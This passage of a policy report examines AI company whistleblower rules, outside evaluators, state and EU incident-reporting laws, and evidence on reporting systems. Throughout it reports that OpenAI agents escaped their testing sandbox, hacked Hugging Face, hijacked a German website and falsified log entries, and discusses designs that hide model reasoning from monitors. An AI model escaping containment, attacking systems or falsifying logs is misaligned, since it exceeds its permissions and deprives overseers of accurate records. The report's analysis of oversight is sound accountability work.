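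### Three disclosures under OpenAI's policy

AIWI called OpenAI's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but the policy does not mention outside evaluators. Under it, staff are always free to report to an "outside authority", meaning a legislature, an agency that enforces laws or a body legally authorised to receive reports. METR clearly does not qualify, since it is a non-profit. Even a government evaluator such as CAISI may not qualify, because it tests models by agreement and doesn't enforce laws.

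OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as an example of misconduct. It also lists using communication channels that OpenAI has not approved, under both business records and security. The Future of Life Institute's score of 0 for protecting reports to outsiders was unfair for reports to regulators but fair for reports to independent safety bodies.

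Much depends on what "unauthorised" means, and the policy does not specify who can authorise a disclosure. An employee handbook or security policy may, but the public can't read those. OpenAI has also published an account of the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, but those terms bind the testers. An engineer who has never seen the contract can't tell from that account what to give them.

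Suppose an engineer helping with the Hugging Face investigation wants to give logs to METR. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, so the engineer may share logs from those dates on OpenAI's own systems. The engineer then finds the same behaviour in logs from May. Giving those to METR would probably be an unauthorised disclosure, even though METR's team is working in the same building under a contract with the company. The safer course is to tell Compliance that the evaluators are missing something important. The policy protects that as an AI Safety Concern but sets no deadline for an answer.

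An engineer who had already sent the May logs could make two arguments. First, the policy forbids retaliation against anyone for "participating in an investigation", although the context suggests that this means OpenAI's own investigations. Second, the policy's EU appendix mentions disclosure to "civil society organizations", which could include METR, but only as an example of public disclosure, which EU law protects in limited circumstances. Relying on either argument without a lawyer's advice would be risky.

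The second disclosure resembles Balesni's. A researcher writes a proposal that companies should avoid a certain design, removes every technical detail and sends it to an outside expert. If nothing confidential remains, the ban on disclosing confidential information shouldn't apply. But the proposal's existence can still reveal something, because if an OpenAI researcher suddenly argues against one design, a well-informed reader may guess that OpenAI is considering it.

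The researcher is poorly placed to judge this alone, and a second reader from outside the project could check the text in an hour. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing. The policy doesn't specify whether a manager's agreement is enough, or whether approval to speak to someone also covers sending them a document and the app used to send it. Sending the proposal over Signal could be misconduct even if its contents are harmless.

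In the third disclosure, the easiest to judge, an engineer reports to the California Attorney General that OpenAI has published a misleading summary of a safety test. The policy expressly allows this and protects all personnel, not only safety staff. The engineer should still send only the documents the report needs, because OpenAI has a rule against taking documents outside its systems.

California is now also suing OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. A report about those weeks could become evidence in the case. This doesn't remove the policy's protection, but it makes legal advice more urgent and anonymity harder to keep.

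OpenAI's rules therefore have the odd result that an employee can, without telling anyone, give safety evidence to an official who is suing the company, but needs permission to give the same evidence to evaluators the company invited in.

Phone inspections also weaken the protection for reports to officials. OpenAI says it cannot trace anonymous messages on its Integrity Line, but its policy does not limit what investigators may look at when they ask an employee to unlock a phone. While looking for something else, they could find a call to the Attorney General, a lawyer or a support group.

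### Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's newer terms

Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team about anything outside a few named categories, whereas OpenAI staff have to check that somebody has permitted a disclosure. METR's researchers also work on Anthropic's own systems, so its staff have an approved channel and little reason to use a private one.

The exception for model architecture would have mattered in the Astra dispute. Anthropic says this information has a high risk of leaking, and the Astra story suggests Anthropic is right. But Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture itself, because some designs could hide a model's reasoning. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry could presumably tell METR that the chain of thought had become less informative, but not why. The rule also covers only METR, so it wouldn't help an employee who wanted comments from an independent expert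 with no contract.

OpenAI's terms of 16 November are narrower. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of its four evaluators, can speak freely to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

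That answer is fair, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to speak in confidence. If OpenAI had approved one employee in five at random, and three people had seen a flaw, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three was on the approved list. In practice, OpenAI probably approves the people closest to the work under assessment. The list will therefore be more likely than in this example to include someone who saw a flaw in what the assessors came to study, and less likely to include someone who saw a flaw elsewhere.

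The terms of a second evaluator, the non-profit Transluce, offer a partial remedy. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disagreements directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. If OpenAI refused an interview, the committee would learn of the refusal, but not what the employee would have said.

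Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately.

### How strict the limits should be

Companies can make a strong case for strict limits on sharing. A company can sometimes contain a leaked document, but it can't make a competitor forget a good idea about model design, and one sentence may be enough to convey it. Outside researchers talk to several companies and to one another. Companies also face cruder threats. The Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national was arrested, weeks before the dismissals became news, for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings. A company that knows it is a target has to investigate leaks, and it can't exempt safety staff.

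Leaks can also damage safety. A rival that reads about a powerful but hard-to-monitor design may copy it, and Pachocki and the three researchers all said they feared that kind of race. And if every employee may decide privately which secrets to disclose for the public good, one confident employee's bad judgement is enough to expose a secret that should have been kept.

The case for wide limits on sharing is that some safety work requires staff to talk to people outside their company. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and he could hardly do that without speaking to anyone outside OpenAI. Outside evaluators need these conversations too, since a team of six depends on company staff to tell it where to look.

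Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey that would test their claims. But the claims are plausible, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be confident of avoiding it.

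On balance, the default for sharing safety information should depend on who receives it. Evaluators under contract, who work on company equipment and can't publish agreed secrets, should be told everything except a short list of exclusions. For outsiders with no contract, a company can reasonably require prior approval, as long as it answers quickly. It can fairly ban disclosure of its secrets to journalists and rival companies, except where the law protects the disclosure.

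### What a written rule has to settle

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A rule that would have helped Korbak, Balesni and the security staff who questioned them has to settle the following questions.

- Which people and organisations are approved, for which subjects and until when? Greenblatt was at once Redwood's chief scientist, METR's contractor and the writer of a proposal about model design. Permission to discuss one of these subjects with him was not obviously permission to discuss the others.
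- Which information is off limits? The categories need examples, and staff need somewhere to take a safety concern that falls inside one. For model architecture this could be a cleared government expert or a member of the Safety and Security Committee.
- Who can approve a disclosure, and how long do they have? Approval should be in writing, and a request should go to a second named person if nobody answers within, say, three working days.
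- Which apps may people use, and who keeps the messages? If the company wants no Signal chats, it has to provide a convenient alternative.
- May an employee speak to an evaluator without the company knowing? If not, the company should say so openly and not leave staff to find out.
- When may investigators ask to see a personal phone? Messages to lawyers and public authorities should be out of bounds, and an independent lawyer could do the search.
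- What follows from an honest mistake? Someone who reports their own error within minutes, as Wang says she did, should normally expect a correction and a warning. Punishing prompt confession teaches people to stay quiet about the next one.
- What does a person accused of a breach learn? They need to know in writing what information they allegedly mishandled and when, with a chance to reply before someone outside their management chain.

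The rule must also state that nothing in it limits reports to public authorities. A company could then test it on the logs, the proposal and the Attorney General's report. If two managers working separately reach different answers on any of these cases, the rule needs more work before staff have to rely on it.

OpenAI said in October that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November terms set out how staff may deal with four selected evaluators, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a general rule for anyone else staff might consult.

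## Reporting safety information to governments, competitors and the public

Companies themselves also disclose safety information to governments, competitors and the public. The law requires some of these disclosures. For the rest, companies decide whom to tell about a problem and how much detail to give.

### What companies must tell governments

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An incident must have caused harm to count, unless it involves a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

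The incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal.

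New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has the same definition and four items as California's law, but a deadline of 72 hours. According to the text on the New York State Senate site, the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. In California, a company could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident while its lawyers were still debating the definition, but in New York that debate would not delay the deadline. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

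The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the company knows its model was involved or considers it reasonably likely. A company can choose not to sign the Code and show compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

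| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline for first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its part, the company's response, advice to authorities |
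| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report with the root cause within 60 days |

None of these rules would cover the earlier example of a biological weapons test that ran on a weakened model, since nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone. The Code defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Companies have to include near misses only when they are connected to an incident that did happen.

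Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company can specify. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. The summaries give officials regular information about models that the public can't yet use, but only if the company assesses the risk.

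### One attack, three clocks

The attack on Hugging Face shows how these deadlines would work. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. The date OpenAI made that link isn't public, so the latest a deadline could have started running is 21 July.

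Counting from that day, New York's deadline would have been 24 July, had its law been in force. The EU's five-day limit for cyberattacks would have ended on 26 July, and California's 15-day limit on 5 August. OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts on 26 August, three weeks after the last deadline. A first report filed by any of these deadlines would therefore probably have described an attack by one or two agents rather than about 700. In California and New York, the company would not have had to correct that report, because amended reports are voluntary. Under the Code, it would have had to provide an update by 23 August.

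The attack probably never triggered California's reporting deadline. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with the definition of a reportable incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Because nobody was hurt, only the clause on deception could apply. In July they thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to solve their task. They found it hardest to argue that the attack showed a materially increased risk of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

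They did think the attack arguably fell outside the law's exception for some evaluations. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's account, which included evidence that agents had falsified some log entries, came out 16 days later. That evidence makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but whether catastrophic risk increased remains a matter of opinion.

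This trigger is badly designed because a company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until somebody has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures, even when nobody is hurt. A company could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem, and officials could ask for more later.

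The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many trivial reports can overwhelm an agency, but if ten companies each reported 80 incidents a year, it would receive 800 short forms, or about three per working day, which seems manageable.

The EU duty probably had a better chance of applying. The Code explicitly lists cyberattacks and does not require physical injury. The main model involved was an internal research model, but another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product that OpenAI had not reserved for internal use. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is not clear whether these included the European AI Office. The Commission could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026, after the five days had passed.

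### When reporting is left to the company

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that voluntary reporting can miss many incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

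In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta have published reports of their own incidents. Companies that publish little may have had just as many, but they have no general duty to tell the public. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which is an argument for requiring every company to report.

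OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but a year later, in August, it asked California for stronger rules that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to meet new cybersecurity requirements. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the safeguards might also be necessary. His objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power, but very little against a wider duty to submit a four-item form.

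Companies also promise to report some things that no law requires them to. In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic committed to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards. It also promised to report worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to organisations such as government AI safety institutes (the American one is now called CAISI and the British one the AI Security Institute). Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform the authorities, and only when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety.

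A notice tied to a threshold works only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but another company could use the same uncertainty as a reason to send no notice. A report due on a fixed date avoids this problem.

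### Sharing with competitors

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability could be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A threat could be a group that one company has banned for planning cyberattacks and that may open an account with another.

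The Forum doesn't appear to publish a log of what its members exchange, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. The members' safety frameworks give some idea of what they intend to share. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon plans to exchange threat patterns and responses through the Forum, and that Microsoft seems to share substantial detail about its safeguards. None of this shows whether a warning from one company has ever changed what another did. Six members signed the agreement, but xAI and the Chinese companies were not among them.

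Competition law limits what rivals may discuss. Companies that swap prices, customer lists or release dates can face accusations of collusion. Sharing technical warnings is much safer. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement was about cybersecurity, and lawyers may be less comfortable with companies exchanging information about what unreleased models can do, since rivals would also learn how far ahead a company is.

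A joint promise not to build something raises more legal doubt than a shared warning. One company can warn the others that a new design hides a model's reasoning, and each can then decide alone what to do. If they agree to avoid the design, as Balesni and Greenblatt wanted, a competition authority might treat this as an agreement between rivals to restrict their products. Explicit government permission for such agreements would remove the doubt.

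Commercial secrecy may limit sharing more than the law does. Jailbreaks are easy to share because every company wants them fixed and no company's product depends on them, but describing how a company found a dangerous capability may reveal how it trained the model. The Forum's members are therefore likely to be better at sharing information about attackers than about their own models.

### What the companies promise to share

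SaferAI scored each company's promises to share information with industry peers and governments.

| Company | Score | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Threat intelligence for industry partners, and more detail for the UAE government |
| Anthropic | 90% | Notices to the US government, and dangerous capabilities to safety institutes and the Forum |
| Amazon | 75% | Threat sharing with other providers and government agencies |
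| Google DeepMind | 50% | A list of what it would share, but vague recipients |
| OpenAI | 10% | Work with government and industry, without naming what it would share |

Six of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. Much of the difference in scores comes from small differences in wording. A company that writes "we will notify the government" breaks its promise if it stays silent, but one that writes "we may notify the government as appropriate" can keep its word without ever notifying anyone. Some companies also lost marks for mentioning outsiders only as advisers, not as recipients of information.

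xAI moved from one kind of wording to the other. In February 2025 its framework committed it to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and used "would" for its commitments. The August 2025 version says "we may notify" and uses "may" throughout. xAI also dropped a promise that outside testers would examine its safeguards, and now says only that it may give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for the changes and lowered xAI's scores for information sharing, among other criteria.

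Companies need some discretion, because nobody can list every possible emergency in advance. But they could commit to sending a notice and keep discretion over its contents. For example, a company could promise to contact a named agency within five days of finding a dangerous capability and decide at the time how much technical detail to include.

The scores rate what companies have promised, not what they have done. OpenAI got 10%, yet it has given American and British government testers access to its products and published far more about the Hugging Face attack than any law required. Anthropic's 90% is based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. A high score makes it easier to tell when a company breaks a promise, but doesn't show that the company has ever sent a notice.

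### What the public can read

When a company releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. The report can be part of the longer model report, or system card, that most leading companies already publish at release.

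The EU's requirement is looser. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can skip publication for a model similar to an existing safe one.

A report tied to a model's release provides little information about unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Risk Reports in version 3 of Anthropic's RSP come closer to covering unreleased models. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, with some redactions. Each report should explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards relate to one another, and give an overall level of risk. It should also describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry.

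In certain circumstances, Anthropic's rules require a review of a Risk Report by outside experts, who must publish their assessment. The reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and must see the report with few or no redactions. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it said that its current models did not require such a review, though it was running pilots. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that reviews are useful before they become compulsory. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but a government body could do so instead.

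Companies rarely publish their own breaches. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it announced a revision of its RSP and reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than the policy required. It judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. The delay was easy to admit, since three days probably made no difference to anyone's safety, and a company that admits small lapses may still hide large ones. Still, no outsider could have discovered the delay, and staff saw the company treat a missed deadline as something to report and correct.

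Laws like SB 53 could make such admissions rarer, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can now be fined. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for these laws, so a late evaluation under the RSP would not necessarily break the law. But any company will want legal advice before admitting that it missed a deadline it had made legally binding. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. American states could go further and waive the fine when a company promptly reports a minor breach that it found itself.

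### Keeping dangerous detail out of public reports

A company's safety reports, like an employee's public warning, can increase the danger they describe. Hugging Face disclosed the two software flaws that the agents had exploited, which lets other companies check for the same mistakes but could also help attackers if those companies are slow to fix them.

Companies usually write two versions of a sensitive safety report, a full one for people with authority to see it and a redacted one for everyone else. California's SB 53 allows them to remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. From January 2027, the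 state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

For the earlier test on a weakened model, the company could publicly report that it tested biological weapons capabilities, that one run used a version trained to refuse, and that a repeat gave a higher score. It would share the questions and the model's answers only with a regulator or an outside reviewer. The public would then know that the first result was wrong without being given any biological information.

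European officials can also ask for material that companies guard most closely. Signatories of the Code must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture ready for the AI Office. Anthropic withholds this information even from the METR team in its offices.

A private version is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it. California's law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal use, which may contain the earliest signs of a dangerous model. New York's law covers both. Arnold and Llerena warn that summaries held only by a state agency lose much of their value, since states often lack the expertise to handle national security threats. Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak or theft, so a state would do better to share the private version with one capable federal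 body, such as CAISI, than with every agency that asks.

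## Measuring whether the safeguards work

The people paying for hotlines, embedded evaluators and incident reports will want to know whether these safeguards prevent disasters, but they can't find out by counting disasters. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a good reporting system would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be 82% if the system is useless and 90% if it works. Someone who initially gave the system a 50% chance of working should raise that only to about 53% after ten years without one.

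A company can count reports, but a low count can mean either that there are few problems or that people are afraid to report them, as Edmondson found in hospitals. Most of the useful evidence on whether safeguards work comes from fields where wrongdoing is common enough to study in large numbers, especially corporate fraud.

### Hotlines and later lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from a firm that runs reporting lines for other companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts at stake were lower.

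In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two professors summarise an earlier version of the study, with more than 900 companies. A company that used its reporting system more than about five in six companies did, roughly one standard deviation above average, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements than an average company. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

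More internal reports aren't necessarily a sign of trouble. If reports mainly reflected how badly a company behaved, the companies with the most reports should have had the most lawsuits, and they didn't. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that heavy use of an internal system went with more reports to regulators, which should reassure managers who fear that inviting complaints will lead staff to report outside the company.

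Still, the differences in lawsuits are small, and the hotlines may not have caused them. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used theirs less. A competent board may lead to both more hotline use and fewer lawsuits. Every company in the data had a reporting system, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

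*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used US government records of employee complaints to compare companies that employees had accused of wrongdoing with companies that had faced no such accusation. It found that financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies relative to the others, and that the effect lasted at least two years. Part of the fall may have happened anyway, because people tend to report a company when its behaviour is at its worst.

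### Who finds fraud

In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial survey of its members, 2,402 investigators each described the largest case of workplace fraud they had recently handled. A tip first exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times the share that internal audit found. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of the frauds. Customers and suppliers sent most of the other tips. In the United States and Canada, where most leading AI companies are based, tips exposed only 36% of frauds.

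All of these percentages are shares of detected frauds. Nobody knows how many frauds went undetected, or how many an employee saw but did not report.

Tips also tend to come late. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had been running for 12 months, twice as long as one caught by surveillance or monitoring.

Hotlines may reduce fraud losses, but we can't tell by how much from ACFE's figures. The median fraud cost organisations with a hotline $100,000 and those without one $150,000. But the gap was even larger for codes of conduct, at $100,000 with a code and $200,000 without, and it is hard to believe that a document most people sign and forget halves losses. More probably, careful organisations tend to have codes, hotlines and smaller losses.

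*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No single group exposed most of the frauds, which supports keeping several reporting routes open.

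Money made a large difference in their data. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can often sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, against 14% in other industries. They needed the incentive because exposing fraud often damaged their careers, and 82% of the named whistleblowers said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Nobody pays a comparable reward to an AI researcher who reports a danger when no law has been broken.

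AIWI cites an SEC figure that three quarters of award recipients had first reported internally. This could be true whether internal reporting usually works or usually fails. Suppose 1,000 people report problems internally, their employers fix 960, and 30 of the remaining 40 people go to the SEC and win awards. If ten others win awards without reporting internally, 75% of the winners reported internally first, although internal reporting worked 96% of the time. The figure would still be 75% if employers had fixed only 100 of the problems and frightened 870 people into giving up.

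### Aviation and Boeing

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

That failure led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons across the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but doesn't see who wrote the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation they reported to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

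NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, so people do use it. It is much harder to estimate how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, radar and ground-warning equipment improved over the same decades, and there is no otherwise similar country without such a system to compare with. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report.

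Boeing expanded its anonymous reporting system after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

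The following month, an expert panel that Congress had ordered before the accident published its review of Boeing's safety culture. It found that complicated and constantly changing procedures confused employees, and it questioned whether the reporting systems protected people who spoke up. Boeing then said that staff were submitting over 500% more reports than a year earlier and called this progress, which it probably was. The factory had not become six times as dangerous, so the low count in 2023, which looked reassuring, must have left out many concerns that employees did not report or did not recognise as worth reporting.

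### What carries over to AI

A reporting system separate from both the employer and the regulator, like aviation's, would suit AI well. In aviation, NASA acts as a neutral body that takes reports of honest mistakes from individual staff and shares the lessons with rival companies after removing names. Neither the EU's whistleblower tool, which belongs to the regulator, nor the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the companies, does this. A similar body for AI would have to remove more than names, because a description of a training method could both identify the company and reveal its secret.

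ACFE's fraud research found that customers and suppliers send about a third of fraud tips, so an AI company that accepts reports only from employees probably misses some that contractors, evaluators or business users could make. ACFE also found that people who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor. At an AI company, the weakest part of the reporting system may be a team lead who has never learned what to do with a safety concern.

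Fraud reports differ from warnings about AI models mainly because fraud has a clear standard of wrongdoing. An investigator can compare an invoice with the goods in the warehouse. A warning about an AI model is often a forecast, and honest experts can disagree about it even after reading all the evidence.

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million workplace reports that 4,052 of the company's customers received in 2025. Investigators confirmed 74% of the reports about misuse of company assets but only 32% of those about discrimination, which usually depend on somebody's motives. The gap reflects how easy the accusations are to check more than the honesty of the people making them. Many AI safety concerns are also hard to check, so a low confirmation rate would be weak evidence that staff were raising false alarms.

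A company can reduce the problem by separating the fact in each report from the forecast. In the earlier example of a biological weapons test that ran on a weakened model, the fact is which version the testers used, and somebody can check that in an hour. The forecast is that the real model would score much higher. Before repeating the test, the company and the engineer can write down what score would change the release decision.

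Some forecasts cannot be tested this way. If a company adds a safeguard in response to a warning, the predicted harm may never happen, and the person who gave the warning can look mistaken. The company should therefore record what it changed because of each report, as well as whether the reporter turned out to be right.

### What the AI companies publish

Outcome reporting means publishing how many concerns people raised, what they were about and what the company did. AIWI found none at the six companies it rated. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, in which all nine companies scored 0 for measuring effectiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic published their policies without a record of how the policies worked in practice.

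The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its scores would not reflect anything a company has published since. Anyone judging a company now should look for a newer report before relying on the score of 0.

Publishing these numbers is practical, as companies in other industries already do it. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the companies that publish such figures every year. Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so the practice already exists in the AI industry, although company-wide statistics may reveal little about concerns over its models.

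AI companies can reasonably worry that readers would assume the company with the most reports is the most dangerous, although Stubben and Welch's results, if anything, suggest the opposite. Companies could agree to publish their report counts on the same day using the same definitions, or a law could require it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to share the reports from their anonymous safety channel with directors every quarter, so those companies should have the data.

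### How known cases came to light

The next table sorts twelve well-known cases by who first made each one public.

| Route | Case | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Press | OpenAI's exit agreements | May 2024 |
| Press | xAI's "Project Skippy", which asked staff for videos of their faces to train its model | July 2025 |
| Press | OpenAI agents' hijack of a German website | September 2026 |
| Press | Harder-to-read reasoning in OpenAI's Astra | September 2026 |
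| Former staff | Computing shortages on OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 |
| Former staff | Google's lifelong non-disparagement clause | October 2026 |
| Evaluator | Weak evidence in Anthropic's February risk report | May 2026 |
| Evaluator | Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | October 2026 |
| Company | Anthropic's use of non-disparagement clauses | July 2024 |
| Company | Anthropic's evaluations finishing three days late | October 2024 |
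| Victim | The agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Public authority | California's claim that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | 2026 |

The route records who published a case, not who noticed it first. For example, anonymous insiders gave Business Insider the documents about Project Skippy, and they were worried about how xAI might use recordings of their faces. So staff who talked to reporters probably contributed a good deal to the cases in the press rows. Hugging Face could disclose its case within days because the attack had left evidence on Hugging Face's own servers. A danger inside a company's own systems rarely leaves evidence with an outsider in this way.

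None of the twelve cases shows a company fixing a dangerous model after an employee reported it internally. Such cases surely exist, but they rarely become public. A satisfied employee has no reason to call a journalist, the company may see nothing to gain from announcing that it nearly made a mistake, and both may want to protect the employee's privacy. The table would look the same whether internal channels had caught hundreds of problems or none, so it can't show how often they work. It also leans towards OpenAI, which journalists watch closely.

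### A measurement plan

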